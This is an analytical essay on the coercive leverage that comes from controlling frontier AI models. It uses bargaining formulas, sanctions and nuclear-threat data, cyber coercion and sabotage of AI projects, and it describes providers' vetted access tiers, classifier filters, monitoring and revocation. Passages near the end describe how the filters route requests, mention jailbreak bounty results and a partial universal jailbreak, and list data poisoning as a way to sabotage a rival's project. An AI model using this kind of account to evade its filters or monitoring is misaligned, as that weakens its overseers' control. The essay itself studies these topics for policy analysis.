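A holder that cuts off a customer also loses that customer's fees, and other customers may start looking for a supplier they trust more. Clayton and colleagues set this problem aside by having the hegemon threaten very small firms one at a time, so that losing any one of them doesn't hurt it. That assumption is reasonable for a provider that drops a single foreign start-up, but not for Anthropic cutting off a whole continent, since most of its consumer use is abroad.

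*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) includes the holder's losses. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model in which two sides with equal bargaining power share the gain from an agreement equally. If a breakdown costs the target Lᵢ and the coercer Lⱼ, the concession is

x = ½ (Lᵢ − Lⱼ)

If the target would lose 50, as in the example, and the holder would lose 10, the concession is 20. The target gives up 20 instead of losing 50, the holder receives 20 instead of losing 10, and each is 30 better off than without an agreement. If the holder would also lose 50, it gets nothing, even though the cut-off would hurt the target just as much. This calculation quantifies Hirschman's point about unequal losses.

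The paper also assumes a social norm against giving in to coercion, so supply can fall by a certain share before the target's government comes under political pressure. If the public would tolerate a 20% fall, moving from a model worth 100 to one worth 80 creates no pressure. Withholding a model with only a small lead may therefore produce no concession, even where the target suffers a real loss.

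A long cut-off can also end up hurting the holder more than the target. Suppose it costs the holder 6 a month in revenue, while the target's monthly loss starts at 20 and falls by 4 each month. After three and a half months their monthly losses are equal, and from then on the holder loses more. A target that expects this has good reason to wait, and the holder's threat to keep the model switched off indefinitely becomes hard to believe.

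The government that makes a threat may not bear the losses from carrying it out. If Washington threatens to cut off a foreign government's access to an American company's AI, Washington gets any concession, but the company loses the revenue if access is cut off. Officials then have less to lose than the company does, which makes the threat easier to believe, provided that the company obeys.

The holder may gain more by pressuring firms than by pressuring their governments. In a separate paper on the choice of targets, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that a firm considers only its own losses from complying, which may be far smaller than the hegemon's gain. A foreign hospital group might agree to stop buying Chinese software to keep an American model. The group might lose little by switching, while Washington might value the change highly, and the group's own government might have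 refused the same demand. By this reasoning, a government is harder to pressure, but it can influence firms that the holder cannot reach directly.

### Whether conceding restores access

Even a target that believes the threat has no reason to concede unless it expects to keep its access afterwards. In the example, the user would pay 25 to remove an even chance of losing 50. That assumes the payment removes the danger completely. More generally, let p be the chance of a cut-off if the target refuses, q the chance if it concedes, and L the loss. The most that a risk-neutral target will concede is

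(p − q) × L

If p is one half and L is 50, the limit is 25 when conceding removes the risk of a cut-off. It falls to 12.5 if a one-in-four chance of a cut-off remains, and to zero if the user expects the same risk whether or not it concedes. A holder known for cutting users off unpredictably may therefore extract less than one that threatens rarely and keeps its bargains. A cut-off made purely for safety has the same problem, because no concession by a foreign government would restore access.

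The target also has to consider whether the holder will make further demands. A holder that maintains its lead can repeat the threat next month, so the target may gain very little by conceding once. Durable leverage therefore worsens the assurance problem, because a holder that can expect to stay ahead for longer will find it harder to promise credibly that this demand is its last.

In Clayton and colleagues' basic model, the hegemon takes everything that a foreign country gains by using its services instead of domestic ones. In the example, it would charge the full 20 a month, leaving the user no better off than with its fallback. Foreign governments anticipate this and know that their domestic alternative improves as more firms use it, so they subsidise it and ban the hegemon's service. The hegemon ends up with no power, and every country is worse off than if coercion had been impossible.

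The result is this stark because the model is so simple, and the general version of their theory predicts only a tendency in that direction. In both versions, a hegemon can gain by committing in advance to take only part of what it could, for instance through an international organisation. If a user could trust the holder never to demand more than 10 of the 20, it would still be at least 10 a month better off with the holder's model and would have less reason to leave. The commitment has to bind the holder when it would most like to break it, so a promise that a government can withdraw by letter isn't enough.

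### Why allies concede and rivals become targets

Countries fear further demands from some governments more than from others, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner built a theory of sanctions on this difference. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) modelled how governments imposing sanctions and their targets weigh both the immediate cost of a dispute and the conflicts they expect to have later. Drezner developed the argument in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) with statistics and case studies, including Russia's dealings with the newly independent states around it. He argued that governments often sanction adversaries but rarely win concessions from them, while they seldom coerce allies but can win significant concessions when they do.

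*Serious about Sanctions* explains that adversaries often accept economic damage now to avoid political damage later, because giving in would strengthen their opponent for the next dispute and earn them a reputation for yielding. The essay offers this as the best explanation of why American pressure generally failed against Iran, Iraq, Cuba, China and North Korea, even where it seriously harmed their economies. Allies expect fewer disputes and worry less about what a concession will lead to.

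In terms of the worked example, a target has to subtract the future harm from yielding from the most it would otherwise concede. If that harm is 2 for an ally, the limit falls from 25 to 23. If it is 30 for a rival, the rival concedes nothing, even though a cut-off would hurt both equally. The holder makes a similar calculation. It may accept losses to weaken a rival it expects to face again, but see no reason to accept them to damage a friend.

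Control over hosted models fits this pattern closely. The governments most exposed to a cut-off are friendly to the United States, and Drezner's reasoning suggests they are also the most likely to make concessions to avoid one. China, the main rival, has its own developers and good reason to expect further disputes, so withholding a model from it is more likely to preserve an American advantage than to change Chinese policy.

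Sanctions are an imperfect guide because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. A list of actual cut-offs therefore omits some of the holder's successes, probably including many with allies. Drezner's distinction also depends on what each side expects, which can change. An ally that loses access to a model once may blame a mistake. If Washington then made a demand, the ally would have to plan for another, and would start to consider how yielding could hurt it later, much as a rival does.

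## What threatening to use a capability can extract

A threat to attack with a model could put pressure on a rival such as China, which would lose little if an American company withheld the model. The most a target will concede is still (p − q) × L, but L is now the damage an attack would do, p is the chance of an attack if the target refuses, and q is the chance if it concedes. A threat can fail because the damage would be too small, because the target doesn't believe the attack will come, or because it expects to be attacked whether or not it concedes.

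### Compellence and deterrence

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy in the 1960s, distinguished compellence from deterrence, both of which are forms of leverage. A compellent threat is meant to make the target do something it otherwise would not, such as withdraw its troops from a disputed province, while a deterrent threat is meant to stop the target from doing something it otherwise would, such as sending troops in.

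*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) notes from earlier research that compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A compelled government has to back down in public, while a deterred one can say it never planned to invade. Weapons that reliably prevent an attack may therefore be useless for extracting a concession. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) accuse advocates of a larger American nuclear arsenal of confusing deterrence with compellence.

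### The claim that a lead could be decisive

Some writers on AI expect a lead large enough to make these difficulties irrelevant. They call it a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The idea's best-known advocate, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against a rival with nuclear weapons (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

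*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats such an advantage as possible but warns governments against pursuing it. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear those weapons. Four things have to happen for a lead to become a strategic monopoly.

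The leader first has to get well ahead, and the usual argument for how it could is that AI will take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if all those copies made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. If the leader reached that point six months before its rival, it would make progress that would once have taken five years before the rival got there. But a rival on the same path would still be only six months behind, so the leader would have only that long to use its advantage.

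The leader therefore has to turn better models into usable force quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, sensors that could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, and missile defences that could stop a retaliatory strike. A cyberweapon is software, so the leader could have it soon after its models could write it. Sensors and interceptors would take longer because they have to be designed, manufactured and tested. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce interceptors by the thousand, but building those factories would also take time.

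The lead must also last during this time, which it won't if the rival steals the model or finds a cheaper way to the same result. Finally, the rival must be unable to stop the leader, either by sabotaging its project beforehand or threatening nuclear retaliation afterwards. Nuclear retaliation is very hard to rule out. If the rival has 300 missiles and the leader can destroy or intercept 95% of them, 15 still get through. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible, partly because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

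The conclusion can be doubtful even if each step is plausible. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, all four would happen only 41% of the time. A large lead short of a monopoly is more likely, and the history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence about what such a lead is worth.

### What nuclear superiority has obtained

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

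| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has them, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |

After adjustment for other factors, the success rates of threats by nuclear and non-nuclear challengers did not differ significantly. The data therefore don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they also provide no evidence that nuclear weapons help. The United States could not get North Korea to release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 by threatening force, or Iran to release the US embassy hostages in 1979, although giving way would have done little harm to either government's security.

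Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this mainly by the threat's lack of credibility. A nuclear attack over hostages would bring worldwide condemnation and might kill the hostages. Conventional forces can usually achieve what the challenger wants, and the challenger's survival is rarely at stake. In the formula, L is enormous but p is close to zero.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states pick harder fights, which would lower their success rate. They found that 51% of nuclear challengers' demands were over territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other challengers' demands. Another selection effect is harder to rule out. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, Kyle Beardsley points out that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear and non-nuclear states may differ in ways the data don't record.

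Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and argued that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a higher risk of one and hold out for longer. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that the superior side is over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals. He also criticises Sechser's dataset in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013). Hardly anything in the dataset predicts success and some results favour militarily weaker states, which he takes as a sign that the coding is wrong.

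The two sides largely count different things. Kroenig's data come from a general list of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85% of them involve no coercive threat. The list records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets. Kroenig's result may therefore show that states with more weapons tend to do well in crises, but not that their threats changed anyone's mind. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser also doubts that Kroenig has overcome the older case against the value of superiority when each side can destroy the other.

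The size of the gap may matter too. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* reports that superiority is associated with victory in crises when the two arsenals are similar, but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. A state with a far smaller arsenal will normally give in before a crisis begins. If it doesn't, it probably believes its survival is at stake and will accept terrible risks. The data on crises therefore leave out the stronger side's easiest successes, as the data on sanctions do.

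Downes and Glaser object that both camps mostly count disputes in which nobody made a nuclear threat. They find only ten nuclear compellent threats in nine cases since 1945, three of which plausibly worked: against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962 and against China in 1969. The United States also made concessions over Cuba, promising not to invade and secretly agreeing to remove its missiles from Turkey. In the published version of their argument, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) say that a nuclear advantage should help when the threat comes as a surprise, because a target that knew about the weapon beforehand has already decided that the dispute is worth the risk.

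A sudden lead in AI could produce such a surprise. The leader would have to hide the capability while the dispute developed and then reveal it convincingly, which it could do only once.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Japan surrendered days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data exclude this case because they leave out demands between states already at war.

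After Japan surrendered, the United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear states include none by the United States in those years. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. In July, the United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima, to Britain. Stalin lifted the blockade ten months later, only after an airlift had shown that the Western powers could supply the city without his permission.

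The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred worse Soviet actions, such as an attack on the Berlin airlift or an invasion of Western Europe. It was also weaker than it looks now, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet bomb project. The United States never carried them out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A leading state that could end a rival's programme by force may still decide that the consequences would be too severe, and advocates of a decisive AI lead have to assume that it would be willing to act.

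### Why cyberattacks coerce poorly

Current models help far more with hacking than with weapons of mass destruction, so the record of cyber coercion is a closer comparison. States constantly break into each other's networks but very rarely win concessions by doing so. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only about one in twenty produced a concession. That rate can't be compared with the rates for military threats, because many of the operations were spying or harassment with no clear demand.

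Unlike displaying a missile, threatening a cyberattack can make the weapon less effective. If a government describes the attack precisely enough to be believed, the target can find the flaw it exploits and repair it. If the threat is vague, the target may think the government is bluffing. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan discuss this problem in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) and conclude that cyber operations have limited coercive value alone but can add to pressure from other instruments, such as sanctions or troops. A government may also want to hide its access to a rival's network because it is using that access to spy.

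The damage is also hard to predict. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, disabled companies around the world, including some in Russia. A coercer that can't tell whether an attack will end within hours or spread to its own firms will have trouble making a believable threat about how much harm refusal would bring.

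Cyberweapons also go out of date. Max Smeets's *A Matter of Time* (2018) describes their power to do harm as transitory, because a routine update can close the flaw a weapon exploits before the weapon is used. This gives the holder a reason to use it while it still works, so it is poorly suited to being held in reserve.

Criminals do coerce with cyberattacks, though. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in 2021. Ransomware avoids several of these problems because the demand comes after the attack, so the victim knows the attack is real. Payment is also supposed to buy a key that reverses some of the damage. A government could try the same with a rival's power grid, but it would be demanding a change of policy, and most governments value their policies far more than the money a ransom would take. It would also usually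 have to reveal itself, which invites retaliation.

### Whether a model that keeps finding flaws changes this

Much of the argument so far assumes that usable flaws are scarce. Suppose a human team finds one in the target's systems every two months, and each stays open for six months. The team will have about three at a time, so revealing one to prove its ability uses up a third of its stock. If a model finds ten a month and they stay open just as long, its owner will have about 60 and can reveal one as proof while keeping the other 59.

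It also matters less that updates close flaws, because newly found ones replace them. Frontier models therefore weaken two of the standard reasons for thinking that cyberattacks are a poor means of coercion. They do less to make the damage predictable. Finding a flaw in an office network does not give an attacker the means to cause a lasting blackout, and the models' successes against whole simulated networks came mostly where nobody was defending them.

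The size of the stock also depends on how quickly the target fixes flaws. If the target has a comparable model and fixes each flaw within a month, the attacker's stock falls from 60 to ten. Each grant of access for defence therefore reduces what the holder can threaten to do with the model. To threaten a country this way, the holder has to keep the model from that country's defenders, and may also have to keep it from the companies whose software the country uses. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, the repairs went to every user who installed the update, including users in countries the United States might one day want to threaten.

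Capable models thus make cyber coercion more practical than it was in the years Valeriano and colleagues studied, mainly against countries that repair slowly and lack good models. China doesn't fit that description well, and many of the countries that do are small enough for a large power to coerce by other means.

### Why a feared lead invites sabotage

Rivals that believe AI could give someone a decisive advantage have a reason to act before anyone gets it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would not race for dominance because it would expect its rivals to disable its project before completion. They argue that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

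*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that rivals could use against a leader in AI. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks, and finally hostilities that go well past AI. The paper argues that a leader could not easily protect itself. Building a data centre underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

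Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state that can threaten sabotage could demand inspections of its rival's data centres. If they are right, one state's lead gives leverage to the states behind it. They describe the threat as deterrence, which fits a project that has not started. Demanding that a rival stop a project already under way is compellence, which is less likely to succeed, judging by the historical record.

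Their preferred means is also the cyberattack, which has the weaknesses already described. They cite Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. However, sabotage can succeed where a threat of sabotage would not, because a successful attack delays the project even if the leader doesn't give in.

Patell and Guest stress that a government may attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is technically possible. It may also misjudge who controls the technology. They cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power. Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider one most likely.

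### How a leader could show restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. In their model, the rival can start a preventive war at cost c or wait and risk a loss V if the leader turns on it. If t is its estimate of that risk, a risk-neutral rival attacks when

t × V > c

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States used a decisive advantage against it, and 20 if it went to war to prevent that. The rival attacks once it puts the chance of the larger loss above 20%. Say it sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get one, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it against the rival. The product is about 34%, so the rival attacks. If reassurance halves the last figure to 40%, the risk falls to about 17% and the rival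 waits. Because reassurance doesn't have to be complete, Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible than it first appears.

Promises alone won't achieve even this much. A leading state with aggressive plans would make the same promises and break them once it was strong enough. Spending money to show good faith doesn't solve this, because the aggressive state would also spend 10 now to gain 100 later. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be large enough, since a state with a decisive advantage would depend much less on what others think of it. The next president might also abandon a promise that was sincere when it was made.

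One proposal is to combine several modest measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, and Congress could require earlier notice of covert operations. A stronger commitment would make attacking first impossible, for example through weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would then need proof that no unrestricted weapons existed, and the sensors would have to be ones that neither side could fool.

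The most concrete penalty Patell and Guest describe is a form of escrow. The United States would put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today. The host country would gain leverage over the United States because it could withhold access to the chips. And if the United States were powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival, it might be able to take the chips back by force.

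## How access to a hosted model is granted, limited and revoked

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would depend on machines that someone else can switch off, as most users of frontier models already do. The leverage this control gives depends partly on how selectively it can be used. A provider that can remove a single feature from a single ministry can carry out a threat with less harm to itself than one that can only turn a model off for everyone. A request to a hosted model passes through a series of checks, most of which companies built to stop hackers rather than to put pressure on governments.

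### Structured access

Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022), before most of these checks existed, that developers should think less about which information to publish and more about what they let people do. A developer that hosts a model can allow some uses and block others without giving people the model's weights.

Shevlane concludes that no amount of published know-how gives people only the beneficial uses of a model. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A host can instead set rules for each use and withdraw a single ability that turns out to be dangerous.

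Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces today's restrictions to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2 as an example, because OpenAI published the weights of each version and users could modify them.

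### What a provider knows about a user

Customers with ordinary accounts give the provider an email address, a means of payment and the IP address their requests come from. Providers ask for more when the capability is more dangerous. OpenAI began checking the identity of API customers in 2025, but an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it was verifying organisations rather than individual users. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI now requires individuals in its vetted security programme to show a government ID and sign in with a physical key that they can't copy to another device. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a photo ID from individuals, and a legal name, address and registration number from organisations.

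These checks show who opened an account, and the physical key makes the account harder to share. The checks only sometimes reveal citizenship. Anthropic accepts a passport, which states the holder's citizenship, but also a driver's licence, which usually doesn't. A company's registration number shows where it is incorporated, but not the citizenship of the engineers who will use the model.

Country rules depend on knowing where users are. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their API traffic the following month, enforcing an existing policy on which countries it served. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Alibaba and Zhipu AI responded by inviting those developers to switch to their own models. Users can disguise their location, and it can be hard to establish even when the customer cooperates. The Decoder describes a developer whom OpenAI warned about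 traffic from unsupported regions. About 5% of the traffic apparently came from China or Hong Kong through an app running on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the developer couldn't tell which projects were responsible.

Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever the owned companies operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might use its models to improve their own through distillation. TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the change could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

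Ownership is also a poor guide to nationality. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a Chinese citizen working for a German carmaker could use Claude, but a German working for a Chinese company's Berlin subsidiary could not. OpenAI and Anthropic demanded no concession from Beijing, so their restrictions were not leverage. They gave up revenue to deny a capability, and Chinese developers gained some new customers as a result.

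The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 required separating users by citizenship, which none of these checks does reliably. RUSI quotes it as suspending access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans abroad could have kept access. To cut off only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from every person at every customer, and from the people using products that those customers had built on the models. RUSI attributes the worldwide shutdown to the difficulty of complying.

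### Contracts and vetted tiers

Contract terms set out what an approved customer may do. Under its Daybreak programme, OpenAI limits vetted security users to testing systems they own or have permission to test. It also bans them from reselling access or building it into products for others, and warns that no contract or purchase can guarantee access. Anthropic can approve a security firm to work for clients, as long as the clients never give the model instructions or see its raw output.

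A contract records a customer's promises, but the provider has to find out by other means whether the customer keeps them. Still, the ban on resale is important for leverage, because without it a ministry that lost access could buy access again through a company in a neighbouring country.

Vetting on a large scale began with Project Glasswing in April 2026, when Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added organisations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial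 Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

In October, Anthropic expanded a separate application scheme into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest.

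| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

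All three tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. In April, about 50 organisations could use a model of this class. Six months later, an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for access and might get an answer in two days.

Vetting relies on an applicant's record, which is only a partial guide to what it will do with access. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can submit an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw as evidence. An in-house team needs proof of its employer's security programme and evidence of its own skill. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that such checks won't prevent all misuse. Vetting also gives the provider information about foreign governments. For example, a government team that tests its own state's defences by attacking them has to tell Anthropic its name,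 who leads it and its approximate size.

### One model with different filters

A vetted tier mostly determines which filters apply to a customer's requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and both are the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers inspect requests to Fable 5, the public version. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology filters off and the cyber filters on. Anthropic kept this split between public and vetted access in September, when it made Fable 5.1 public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,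 cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

In early data, the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most Fable customers got nearly the same performance as Mythos users. A provider can therefore withhold one dangerous ability and keep selling the rest, without training a weaker model for export. It could use the same method to vary access by country as well as by customer. Chicago Policy Review expects close allies to bargain for better models and guarantees against sudden withdrawal, while other partners accept tighter monitoring.

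A filter classifies requests by topic and can't detect why someone sent them, so Anthropic set these filters broadly and accepted that they would block some harmless work. In the company's tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. In a separate bounty programme, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards), but AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

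OpenAI combined filters with a staged release for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated it the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave full access to these abilities only to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the United States government and companies that OpenAI declined to name.

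OpenAI released the version of GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards first to selected Daybreak organisations and then to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so its response to the same request can depend on the account.

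Daybreak has had two tiers since August. At launch, Blue reduced the restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red added a specialised model for checking exploits (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced abilities to Blue, but has done so only for users whose organisations also have Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. OpenAI therefore restricts access to its strongest general model more tightly than Anthropic now restricts access to Mythos.

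### Monitoring and suspension

A customer's purpose may become clear only over many requests. For example, a customer might tell the provider that it is testing its own network, then show this to be false by probing 30 others. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

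Monitoring also reveals what a customer is worried about. A bank that scans its software with a hosted model sends the provider its code and gets back a list of weaknesses, some of which may take months to repair. A holder that wanted leverage by threatening to use the capability could learn from those records where an attack would work. Anthropic rules out using the data for anything unrelated to safety, but a foreign ministry has to trust that the policy will last. Some organisations are exempt from the retention rule, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in clouds they control. Either arrangement limits what the provider can see, but the provider can still cut off the customer's access.

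The provider can refuse one request, send it to a weaker model, withdraw a customer's vetted status or close the account. A customer that loses only its vetted status can normally keep using the public models. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw vetted access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some cut-offs are automatic. If a customer exceeds the user limit for one of the higher tiers, all its workspaces lose that access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after an error in its verification process, and told them to apply again without guaranteeing approval.

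OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes the checks harder to cheat, but it would undermine an attempt at coercion. A ministry that lost access without explanation couldn't tell whether it had broken a rule, encountered a software error or displeased the US government, so it wouldn't know which concession, if any, would restore its access. A holder that wants a concession has to tell the target what it wants, and the target may then make the demand public.

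### What finer control does to a threat

Precise controls can make a smaller threat more effective than a larger one. With equal bargaining power, the concession is half the difference between the target's loss and the holder's. Suppose a country would lose 50 if it were cut off from every model, and the holder would lose 40. The holder can get ½ × (50 − 40) = 5. If it threatens to cut off only the vetted cyber access of the country's banks and ministries, the country might lose 30 and the holder 4. The concession rises to ½ × (30 − 4) = 13. The smaller threat is also easier to believe, because the holder would lose a tenth as much by carrying it out.

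Providers can easily single out an organisation, a group of its staff or a subject, but they can hardly single out users by citizenship. The controls would therefore suit a government that wanted to pressure one foreign ministry. Keeping a model from all foreigners requires much less precise controls, as Anthropic's American customers found in June.

Opening the access tiers to more foreign users makes more of them depend on the model, which increases the leverage that comes from being able to withhold it. But these users also make repairs with the model, which reduces the leverage that comes from threatening to use it against them.

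A customer could escape most of these controls by persuading the developer to install the weights on the customer's own servers. The developer might still encrypt the weights so that they work only with a secret key, or issue a licence that expires. Shevlane calls control over local copies an uphill struggle, because the user owns the machine and the developer can't directly monitor what happens on it. Cutting off the user also takes longer. In the earlier example of a fallback that catches up over five months, a licence with three months left would reduce the user's loss from 50 to 8.

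Anthropic controls who can use Claude's vetted tiers even when customers reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because those customers must first link their cloud accounts to Anthropic's portal.

### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic argues for tiered access because it wants the owners of important software to make repairs before similar models become common. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

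The rapid widening of access supports this account. A company that meant to use access for coercion would have little reason to rush its customers into making repairs that last after their subscriptions end. However, commercial motives also favor wider access. Axios notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from restricted models while they consider going public.

Even a sincere attempt to help defenders requires someone to decide who counts as one. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse the excluded have. Anthropic's October rules list the evidence that most applicants need, which partly answers the question about criteria. Recourse is still weak, because a rejected applicant can only wait seven days and reapply to the same company.

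Criteria that sound technical can also have political effects. Anthropic's attention to attacks that could affect over 100 million people favours large software vendors. A national power company with five million customers could not qualify on that basis alone. The vendors' patches would help protect it but would not fix the code it wrote itself, and its government might reasonably prefer its own cybersecurity agency to set the priorities. Anthropic also requires government and in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test. A bank can confirm this easily, but after a coup Anthropic would have to decide whose authority counted.

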